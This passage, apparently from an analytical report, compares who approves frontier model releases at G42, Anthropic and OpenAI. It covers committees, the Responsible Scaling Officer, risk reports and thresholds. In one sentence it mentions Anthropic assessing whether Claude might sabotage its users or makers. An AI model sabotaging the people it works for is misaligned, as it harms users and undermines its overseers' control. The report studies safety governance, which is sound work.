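- An external review of whether the framework itself is adequate, including a comparison with industry standards.

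The third goes beyond what some other companies promise. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, outside reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures but not whether the results were good. G42 promised that outsiders would review the quality of its rules as well as its compliance with them. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for external audits, the highest score of the twelve companies, but only 25% for internal audits, because those check compliance rather than whether the safeguards work.

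The quoted clauses do not name an auditor or commit G42 to publishing the findings. A compliance auditor can check whether the six-monthly reports reached the board, because G42 specifically promised them. But if a junior manager approved a release without consulting the board, the auditor might have to record no breach, since the published rules do not reserve that decision for anyone. The review of the framework's adequacy would be the better opportunity to raise this problem.

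Evidence that the audits took place is thin. In October 2025, G42 still wrote that "we will conduct annual external governance audits to ensure compliance". It also listed external auditing among 23 responsible-AI initiatives, many under way and the rest scheduled, but did not make clear which group the audits belonged to. The report describes no completed audit of the framework. G42 may still have been on schedule, because it had published the framework only eight months earlier. Counting from publication, the first annual round would have been due by February 2026.

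G42 kept its promise to publish a transparency report with the October document, which it intends to be the first in an annual series. At launch, it had said the report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments". The document explains at length how G42 assesses risk, but gives no threshold assessment results for any named model. It also assigns oversight of model compliance, safety protocols and incident response to a committee with a different name from the Governance Board, which G42 had given these duties in February.

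## The committees G42 described in October 2025

In October 2025, G42 described a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee (the frontier committee), which approves uses of AI before deployment. The Governance Board's published duties don't include this power. G42's first Responsible AI Transparency Report presents the committee as one of five bodies concerned with responsible AI (RAI). Dangerous capabilities are only part of the five bodies' work, which also covers bias, privacy and other everyday harms.

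### Five bodies and their superiors

| Body | Main powers | Who is above it |
|---|---|---|
| RAI Executive Council | Sets priorities; gives final approval to RAI policies; oversees roles and reporting lines | The group's chief executive, the source of its authority; it reports to the G42 Board |
| Frontier committee | Assesses and approves frontier, sensitive and high-risk uses; plans for incidents and carries out the plans | Presumably the Council |
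| RAI Review Committee | Assesses and approves AI products; investigates incidents; can halt projects | Presumably the Council |
| RAI Team | Runs the process day to day; signs off projects | The Council and senior leadership |
| RAI Ambassadors | Assess risks inside their own business units | The unit leaders who appoint them |

The Council has "strategic decision-making authority" over processes, policies and people, so it decides how G42 reviews its models and who reviews them. Its listed functions do not include approving or refusing a particular model, or settling disagreements between the two committees. As the highest RAI body, it would still be the natural place to take such a disagreement.

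Peng Xiao signed the foreword to the transparency report as chief executive, and *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) still gave him that title in October 2026. His backing should help the Council when the head of a business resists it. But he can presumably withdraw authority he has granted, so the Council is a poor check on him. Xiao has also publicly supported open frontier models, so the Council might have to persuade him first if it wanted to keep one closed.

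Under the October arrangement, the Council reports to the G42 Board, presumably the group's board of directors, and makes recommendations "where appropriate". The published clauses of the February framework contained no route from the safety body to the directors. The Council also reports to shareholders as required. However, G42 lists the duty to report to the Board under "People", straight after duties about staff roles and incentives, and describes it as reporting on "these matters". On a narrow reading, the directors might hear about staffing and incentives but not about a worrying test result.

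The Council may not have started work by October 2025. G42 had written its terms of reference and described it as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it was not yet meeting. The frontier committee's status is also unclear. G42 lists the Council and both committees among its 23 RAI initiatives without saying which had started. It reports that 92% of full-time employees had completed basic AI training, but doesn't say how many models any committee had approved or turned down.

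Of the five bodies, only the RAI Review Committee is explicitly given the power to stop work. It can recommend changes, request more safeguards or, "in extreme cases", halt a project that poses unacceptable risks or fails to meet ethical standards. G42 does not list the same power for the frontier committee, even though that committee handles the riskier systems. This may be a drafting oversight, and it may not matter much if both committees have to review a frontier model.

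G42 also describes the Review Committee as independent, with no conflicts of interest with any team in the group. That is a strong claim for an internal committee, and outsiders cannot check it because the transparency report does not name the members of any of the five bodies. In February 2025, outsiders could still see that one of the Governance Board's four members ran the company that built the models.

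The RAI Team does most of the daily work. It assesses risks, advises product teams on how to reduce them and signs off projects. G42 wants the Team to include AI ethicists, policy specialists, technical researchers, lawyers and programme managers. Staff who have spent months helping to fix a model may find it hard to judge the result objectively, so the committees' separate reviews are useful.

The ambassadors are closest to the projects and should often be the first to notice a problem. But each business unit's leaders appoint its ambassadors, who may hesitate to raise a concern that would delay their boss's launch. Their direct line to the RAI Team offers some protection.

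### From first assessment to launch

A frontier model at G42 should go through roughly these steps, which G42 sets out partly in a flow chart and partly in its descriptions of risk assessments:

1. Before development begins, staff assess the planned system's risks, including its intended use, its data and the people it could affect. The Review Committee reviews the assessment. If the project involves a frontier model, the assessment also goes up to the frontier committee.
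2. During development, staff identify high-risk, "edge" and frontier models and mark them for independent review.
3. Independent teams test the marked models and document the results, the safeguards and any monitoring that the models will need.
4. Before launch, staff carry out a second risk assessment, which should include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). Both committees review the model, and it needs sign-off before it goes live.
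5. After launch, the deployment team monitors the model. Staff report breaches to the business owners, the "second line" (usually a company's risk and compliance staff) and the independent committees.

The first step includes the clearest stopping rule in either of G42's documents. If either committee finds the risk too high, the project team has to work with the RAI Team to reduce it. If they can't, "the project does not proceed". The February rule on missing safeguards doesn't assign that decision to a named body.

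G42 states this rule only for the assessment before development, when nobody can test the model because it doesn't exist yet. A committee can object to a plan to train a model on virus data, but it can't know how much the finished model would help someone make a weapon. The wording for the later assessment is a little softer. The "relevant review committee" must ensure that staff have identified the risks and adequately reduced them, and the team can launch only after "satisfactory completion". This probably has the same effect, since a committee that still thought a model too dangerous could hardly call its assessment satisfactory.

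The frontier committee must sign off before a launch, so a launch would have to wait if the committee failed to meet. Under the February framework, no published rule required the Governance Board to meet before a launch.

G42 is less clear about what counts as "too high". It does not connect the committees' reviews to its Frontier Capability Thresholds or its levels of safeguards. The Review Committee compares systems with the group's "overall risk thresholds", which the transparency report does not define. The frontier committee must verify compliance with "safety protocols", which presumably include the framework, but G42 does not specifically task it with deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

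This vagueness lets the committees object to dangers that the framework's thresholds do not cover, such as help with chemical weapons, but it could also let a committee under pressure accept a risk that a fixed rule would have excluded.

### Which models reach the frontier committee

The frontier committee sees a model only after someone has classified it as frontier. G42 says that staff identify such models but does not specify which staff, and the transparency report contains no test for what makes a model "frontier". If a team classified its model as an ordinary product, only the Review Committee would examine it.

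The timing is also awkward, because in the flow chart staff identify frontier models during development, but the pre-development assessment can reach the frontier committee only if someone has already identified the project as frontier. That early classification would have to depend on plans, such as the model's intended size or use, and staff would need to repeat it after training in case the model turned out to be more capable than expected.

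An engineer who had cleared a new model using the February framework's presumption in favour of weaker models might reasonably conclude that it isn't a frontier model. The committee best placed to question the comparison would then not review the model. G42 could avoid this by sending every new general-purpose language model to the frontier committee, whatever its scores. The committee would have more to read, but G42 does not seem to release enough of these models to make the work unmanageable.

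G42 gives the committee authority over "use cases", meaning particular applications of AI, while the February framework covers models. The difference is small when G42 installs a model for one customer. If a hospital wants to use it to summarise patients' notes, the committee can ask who will read the summaries and what happens when one is wrong. But if G42 publishes the model's weights, strangers will choose how to use it, and the committee can't review every use in advance.

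The committee's remit probably extends to models. Elsewhere in the transparency report, G42 calls it the "RAI Frontier Model & Sensitive Use Case Committee", and the flow chart, which uses a third name, shows it reviewing models before they go live. Publishing a model's weights could also count as a use case. If the committee reviewed only use cases and publication did not count as one, it could approve each of a model's planned uses without anyone having to decide whether the model was safe to publish.

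Open release would also weaken another safeguard G42 has developed, its "flow-down requirements", which can limit what a customer does with a model or oblige the customer to tell people that they are talking to an AI. A company can enforce such terms against a customer who has signed a contract, but much less easily against an anonymous person who has downloaded the weights.

Reviewing how a model will be used makes more sense when another company built it. In November 2026, G42 signed an agreement with OpenAI and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, under which Inception42 will connect OpenAI's models to ADNOC's data, according to CNN Business Arabic's *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«إنسبشن 42»* (2026). OpenAI decides whether to release its models, while G42 would have to judge whether a model was suitable for an oil company's systems, where a mistake or a cyberattack could do physical damage.

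G42 has a separate procedure for AI that it buys from other companies. Staff use a checklist of more than forty questions about matters such as the product's training data, bias testing and legal compliance. The relevant review committees then sign off the assessment. If they find the risks too high, or can't see enough of how the system works to judge them, the purchase does not go ahead. This transparency requirement is demanding because leading developers keep many details of their models secret. It is not known whether G42 used the procedure for the OpenAI agreement.

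### Who gives the final yes

G42 gives the last word on a release to more than one body. The transparency report contains three statements that are hard to fit together:

- The frontier committee must "evaluate and approve" frontier uses before deployment.
- The Review Committee and the frontier committee both review a model before launch, and "sign-off" is required.
- The RAI Team is responsible for approving projects and "greenlighting these as AI initiatives".

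The third statement may be about the start of a project, since greenlighting something "as an AI initiative" sounds like allowing a team to begin work on it. On this reading, the committees would review the first risk assessment and give the RAI Team their views, the Team would then let the project start, and the committees would later approve the launch. This reading fits the wording best, although G42's description of the Team's role doesn't limit it to any stage.

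A launch may instead need the agreement of all three bodies. The committees would judge the risks, and the Team would give final approval after checking that all the assessments were complete. Many companies work like this, with a committee making the decision and an office issuing the paperwork. It would also be the safest arrangement, since any of the three bodies could block a launch.

The committees seem to do more than advise. The frontier committee has a duty to approve frontier uses. The rule that a project stops if either committee finds an irreducible risk before development is even stronger evidence. But G42 also describes both committees as informing the RAI Team of their "assessments", which sounds more like advice than a decision. If they only advise, the Team could approve a model that the frontier committee considered too dangerous.

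G42 makes no exception for frontier models when it describes the Team's responsibility. The Team might still sign off only ordinary projects and leave frontier models to the committees, which would be a sensible way to divide the work.

G42 does not seem to have drafted the report precisely enough for readers to put much weight on any single word. For example, one of the Council's duties is "removing disincentives for neglecting RAI governance steps". Taken literally, this would make it easier for staff to skip the safety process, which is surely the opposite of what G42 meant.

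It is also unclear whether a frontier model needs review by one committee or both. The flow chart shows both reviewing the model before launch, but the description of the pre-deployment assessment refers only to "the relevant review committee". If the frontier committee approved a model and the Review Committee objected, the flow chart suggests that the launch would have to wait. Under the description, the objection might not count, although the Review Committee could still try to use its power to halt the project.

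G42 may already have an internal document that answers these questions, because its workflow lists a "RACI" among its records. A RACI chart shows who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for the outcome, and whom to consult or inform. It normally names only one accountable person or body for each task. If G42 published the row for launching a frontier model, outsiders would know who gives final approval.

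### Permission to depart from the policy

Business leaders at G42 must seek "explicit advance approval for any deviation" from the RAI Policy, on which the five bodies and their procedures are based. G42 assesses these requests under its Enterprise Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the RAI rules. If it grants a temporary exception, it sets a deadline and makes someone responsible for bringing the project into compliance by then. The transparency report does not identify who grants exceptions or describe any role for the Council or either committee in the decision.

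Large companies often have a procedure like this, and it is better than letting managers quietly ignore rules that don't suit them. For example, if a team with a simple translation tool needed another month to finish its documentation, a short exception would do little harm.

A frontier release would be much more serious, and the text can be read either way on whether an exception could cover one. G42 describes the RAI Policy as a set of principles and the 23 initiatives that put them into practice, which include the frontier committee and the Frontier AI Safety Framework. Under this description, permission to depart from the policy could include permission to launch without the committee's approval or without the safeguards that the framework requires.

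But G42 also lists the framework and the RAI Policy as separate documents in its "playbook", the collection of rules and tools for its developers, so an exception to one does not necessarily apply to the other. It would also be strange if an executive could set aside the February framework's restrict-or-pause rules through the general procedure for business risks.

The second answer is more sensible, and G42 may well apply it in practice. One sentence excluding frontier models from the exemption process would make this clear. Without it, a business leader who failed to persuade the frontier committee could try asking someone else for an exemption.

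Temporary exceptions are particularly unsuitable for open models. If G42 published a model's weights under a three-month exception, people could keep using their copies after it expired. Even if the model stayed on G42's own servers, an attacker who got help with a weapon in the first week could still use that help after the exception ended.

### G42 Voice

Staff who think the process has gone wrong can use G42 Voice, an anonymous hotline run by an outside company. G42 says partners and other "stakeholders" can use it too, which presumably includes customers and researchers at partner universities. G42's Whistleblowing and Non-Retaliation Policy sets out the procedures for reporting AI risks anonymously.

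The hotline, G42 Voice, could be valuable when a concern involves the people who would normally handle it, because it bypasses them. Suppose an engineer believes that colleagues have wrongly classified a model as an ordinary product. The engineer could tell the business unit's ambassador, but the head of the unit appointed that ambassador. The engineer could also tell the RAI Team, but it might have already approved the classification.

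G42 uses what it learns from the hotline to improve its RAI processes and support oversight, but it does not specify who at the company receives a report about a model or how soon they must act. No published rule automatically delays a launch when someone makes a report. The Review Committee investigates concerns about systems already in use, so it might take on a report about a released model, but there is no obvious recipient for a report about an unreleased one. In October 2025, G42 was still introducing its structured procedures for reporting AI incidents, and it may have filled this gap since.

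### What became of the Governance Board

The frontier committee appears to have taken over at least some of the Governance Board's work. In its October summary of the framework, G42 describes the committee's oversight in the same words it used for the board in its February 2025 press release. The transparency report does not mention the board or explain why a committee replaced it in the summary.

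The simplest explanation is that G42 renamed the board and gave it the added power to approve frontier uses, in which case the same four officers might sit on the committee. G42 could also have replaced the board with a committee of different people. Or both bodies could exist, with the committee approving particular uses and the board looking after the framework as a whole. That would explain why some of the board's duties, such as proposing changes to the framework, are not on the committee's list, but not why G42 described the two bodies' oversight in identical words.

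Evidence from G42's website is mixed. A longer summary of the framework still named the Governance Board in a copy saved in February 2026, four months after the transparency report came out, but G42 may have forgotten to update it. A shorter page, in a copy saved in May 2026, offers the full framework for download without naming a board or committee or mentioning a revision.

The framework that created the board is better evidence of whether the board still existed. A copy of G42's *Publications* stored in February 2026 still lists the framework with its February 2025 date, and lists nothing newer than the transparency report. If G42 had not amended the framework by then, the board still existed on paper. A transparency report can describe a change of structure, but it would be an odd way to abolish a body that another document had set up.

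It is also unclear who can change the rules. In October, G42 gave the RAI Executive Council final approval of RAI policies and guidelines, and G42 counts the Frontier AI Safety Framework among the documents in its RAI playbook. But the framework gives the Executive Leadership Committee the final decision on any change to it. Both bodies may have to approve a new threshold, or they may have largely the same members. If the Council has taken over this role, an executive who wanted to loosen a threshold might no longer need a proposal from the Governance Board. Making such proposals was one of the board's few firm powers.

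Later documents do not resolve this. A second transparency report would have been due around October 2026 on G42's annual schedule, but there is no public sign of one. A copy of G42's report page from April 2026 still offered the 2025 edition. G42 also does not appear to have published a revised framework or the names of anyone on the Council or the committees.

G42 has continued to refer to the framework, however. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with Credo AI, an AI governance company. The announcement cited the framework, the transparency report and a Responsible AI Compendium as examples of G42's leadership (TechAfrica News, 2026). A company would be unlikely to advertise a framework it had dropped, so the February 2025 rules were probably still in force a year later, whichever body was applying them.

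G42 has also described an "infrastructure-native governance model" that would build compliance and transparency into its computing systems. It hopes that the countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, will copy the design. Such controls could help G42 show its American partners that it was using their chips as agreed, but G42 could keep to those agreements and still run a dangerous model.

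The committees may have changed again since the transparency report. In October 2025, G42 was working from a two-year plan for its RAI programme and intended to replace "temporary solutions" with more lasting ones. It did not say whether any of the five bodies was temporary.

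## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives them this authority. The policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in November. It identifies the decision-makers more clearly than either of G42's documents, but it gives them few fixed rules to apply.

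### The officer

The RSO is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for safety work and receives reports of non-compliance. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy where its meaning is unclear. This is a considerable power, because much of the wording is general.

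Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, held the post in November 2026, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). He had held it before, but in 2024 he handed it to another co-founder, chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and remained chief technology officer, the website AI Productivity reported. The policy doesn't require the officer to give up other work, so someone who helps build a model may also have to judge whether it is safe, as Andrew Jackson did at G42.

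The policy also does not identify the officer's superior. As a member of staff, the RSO presumably answers to Amodei, directly or through another executive. But McCandlish is a co-founder, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned sale of shares to the public, describes a special share that would give the co-founders together 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. He should therefore be harder to push aside than a hired compliance officer. He presumably also owns a large stake in the company, which a delayed release could make less valuable.

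### From risk report to decision

Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, which safeguards it has and how much danger remains. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. It has asked its own AI, Claude, as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section for Claude's review of the assessment of whether Claude might sabotage its users or makers.

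The report and the comments go to Amodei and the RSO for approval. In most cases, the two executives inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, after they have approved the report.

Anthropic does not write a new Risk Report for every release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, but under the policy this analysis does not go through the same approval procedure as a Risk Report. The main control on such a release is the RSO's duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. Outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as relevant, though the launch of Anthropic's most capable model surely should.

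There is no tie-break if Amodei and McCandlish disagree. If Amodei wanted to approve a report so that a model could go on sale, but McCandlish thought its evidence on biological weapons was too thin, McCandlish could presumably block it, because both have to approve the report. Amodei couldn't override him by rewriting the policy, because the chief executive and the RSO propose changes together and the directors approve them.

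Amodei might, however, be able to appoint a different RSO. The policy contains no rule on who chooses or dismisses the officer, or whether the directors must agree. This omission is more serious than the lack of a tie-break, since the RSO's veto would do little to restrain Amodei if he could replace the RSO. The directors also might not hear about the dispute in time, because they receive reports that the two executives have approved, and this one would still be awaiting Amodei's approval.

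| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Board of directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a risk assessment and the plans based on it | Decide together | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards; can require an outside review |
| Go ahead mainly because competitors pose similar risks | Must approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choose outside reviewers | No set role | Gives its views | Must approve |
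| Change the policy | Propose together | Approves | Gives its views |

### What the Trust can stop

The Trust has no financial interest in Anthropic. According to the S-1 filing, it can generally elect and remove a special class of directors who make up a majority of the board. If it believed Amodei was releasing dangerous models, it could install directors willing to replace him. This is a powerful threat, but carrying it out would be a slow way to respond to a launch planned for next week.

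The Trust can directly veto a decision to go ahead only when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in it. Under such an analysis, a model's dangers are considered more acceptable because other companies' models already create similar ones. Any developer in a race would find this argument tempting, so requiring more signatures makes sense. But the chief executive and the RSO would presumably be the first to judge how large a role the argument played. If they rested their case on the model's benefits and mentioned competitors only in passing, they might not need the Trust's consent.

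Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not demanded a review of the August report, and thought it should do so next time (*Anthropic Risk Report*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he objected more broadly that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which looks to him like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The policy partly supports him, because most of the Trust's safety powers are rights to information and outside advice, which can help it discover a problem but not stop one.

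### Reports from staff

An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously. The report can go to the RSO, but staff must also be able to choose at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The directors receive quarterly updates on all reports, and must be told promptly about any that prove true and involve a material safety risk.

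Complaints about the RSO can go to a director, but no matching rule covers complaints about the chief executive, whose decisions matter at least as much. The quarterly updates would help, but three months is a long time to wait if the complaint is that he approved a release without the RSO.

Employees have a fair chance of noticing a problem. Anthropic must give at least 200 of them the full Risk Report and show a lightly redacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance. Until July 2026, it had to show that larger group the unredacted text. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. A non-compliance policy that Anthropic (2026) posted in March also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is easier than accusing a colleague.

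### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic's written rules were stricter when it made its best-known safety determination. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 14 May 2025, tied dangerous capabilities to fixed sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that crossed certain thresholds needed the ASL-3 safeguards. If these were not ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level with interim measures, which the chief executive and the RSO could jointly approve. The directors approved changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust, as they do under the current version.

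Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model could provide more information about such weapons than its predecessors, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Amodei and the RSO, who was probably Kaplan at the time, would have been responsible for the decision, but it is unclear what part each played.

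This favours caution, unlike G42's presumption in favour of weaker models, because Anthropic's staff did not have to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous before adding protections.

The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers), tighter security, and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. Anthropic still promises to keep its protections at least this strong. However, shortly before the activation, version 2.2 had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but the timing meant the company had to meet an easier standard than it would have a month earlier.

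Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Requiring a safeguard achieves little if nobody checks where the company has applied it, and overseeing those checks is part of the RSO's job.

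### From fixed limits to judgement

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the old structure of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

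Under version 2.2, Amodei and the RSO had to judge whether a model's safeguards met a required standard. Anthropic now has to explain in the Risk Report whether a model's benefits justify its risks. So Amodei and the RSO could find that a model had crossed a threshold, that its safeguards fell short of the industry recommendations, and that Anthropic should release it anyway.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

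### How fast is twice as fast?

The second major determination concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Models could improve so quickly that new threats appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

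Doubling here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double that rate, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because experiments would still have to wait for computers.

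Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up the research but other factors are keeping overall progress steady or slowing it. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady or slowing trend might well continue without accelerating. But the revision also ruled out one way of crossing the threshold, and it came a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. The chief executive and the RSO propose such changes and approve the reports that apply them.

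In the public version of that report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. It was less confident in the private version. According to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above two plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public wording understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

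The disagreement was narrow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Even so, readers of the public report would not have known how close the call was, and Amodei and whoever was RSO in August were responsible for approving the report.

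To see what had happened since, METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers between August and late October. Most of METR's team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

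McCandlish replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. In the remarks Brinsa reports, he did not address the criticism of the August wording.

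### The determination of November 2026

On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic announced in its amended S-1 filing that it had determined the threshold was met.

The filing attributes the determination to "we", without naming Amodei, the RSO or the directors. Amodei and the RSO probably made it, since they approve Anthropic's risk assessments and the RSO interprets the policy, but there was no new Risk Report to show that they had followed the usual procedure. The determination was one of the company's most important safety findings, but it appeared in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

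Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows a finding based on expected progress. This is sensible when the evidence arrives late, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. However, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much faster it expected progress to become, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

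The finding triggers Anthropic's plans for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, deeper tests of Claude's behaviour and outside review of the Risk Reports. It does not by itself require a pause. Even the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead may not apply yet, because a model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the threshold. The RSO would have to decide whether a finding about the company's future progress is enough.

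*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It is not clear whether the threshold finding led to the pause or what part McCandlish had in it. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks it should, so this pause was voluntary, and Anthropic could presumably end it whenever it chooses.

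### A named person beside the chief executive

Anthropic defends its looser rules mainly by arguing that one company cannot make the industry safe by pausing alone. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also found lists of required safeguards too rigid for model abilities that nobody yet understood well. Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

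The new policy relies on the judgement of people with a strong interest in the outcome. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A fixed limit would have given the RSO something to cite in an argument with Amodei. Under version 3.4, an RSO who objects has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and a chief executive can always dispute the benefits.

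As an insider, McCandlish has the advantage of seeing test results and forecasts that the public cannot, and as a co-founder he can expect Amodei to listen. He is also answerable in a way that the members of G42's frontier committee are not, because they are unnamed. When METR published its criticism, McCandlish could be expected to reply, and he did.

But outsiders can hold Anthropic's officers to account only if they can judge the officers' decisions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since details that helped competitors go faster could make the danger worse, but the same details would also show whether its officers had judged the danger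 well.

Outside reviewers can partly make up for this, and have already had some effect. METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In September, Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

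The terms of access matter as much as the access. METR staff reviewed another part of the August report under an older arrangement. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, though it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They expected different terms in future.

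Outside review would still not settle a dispute between Amodei and the RSO before a launch. Anthropic could better address such disputes by requiring the directors' consent to appoint or dismiss the RSO, and by sending the directors any written objection before a release. Neither change would require Anthropic to pause when its competitors did not.

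## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on whether a model is too dangerous to release. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to accept its recommendations, and the directors can reverse that decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out these roles. On paper, the SAG has less power than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to approve risk assessments alongside that company's chief executive.

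Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, refers readers to it for details of who approves a release. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company has been planning a revision since August 2026 but does not appear to have published one.

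### Members and chair

Altman or someone he designates appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. The company describes the SAG as "cross-functional", so its members should come from several departments. It does not appear to have published how many members the group has, who they are or who chairs it.

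Because the chair has the final say, the group can avoid the deadlock that could arise on G42's four-member Governance Board. The one-year terms are harder to defend. OpenAI reasonably wants both fresh perspectives and continuity, but a member who opposes a popular launch could be off the group within months, and the person responsible for that launch may be the one who decides on reappointment. No published rule reserves a seat for an outsider or bars the head of a product team from serving.

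### From test scores to a release

The SAG deals with three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

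The procedure has five steps:

1. Before release, staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. They use a version that rarely refuses dangerous questions, and compare its scores with "indicative thresholds" that they set in advance.
2. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack exercise run by experts.
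3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It explains how the model could cause severe harm, which protections would prevent this, how well they work and how much risk would remain.
4. The SAG judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, request more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. Altman or his designate makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk.

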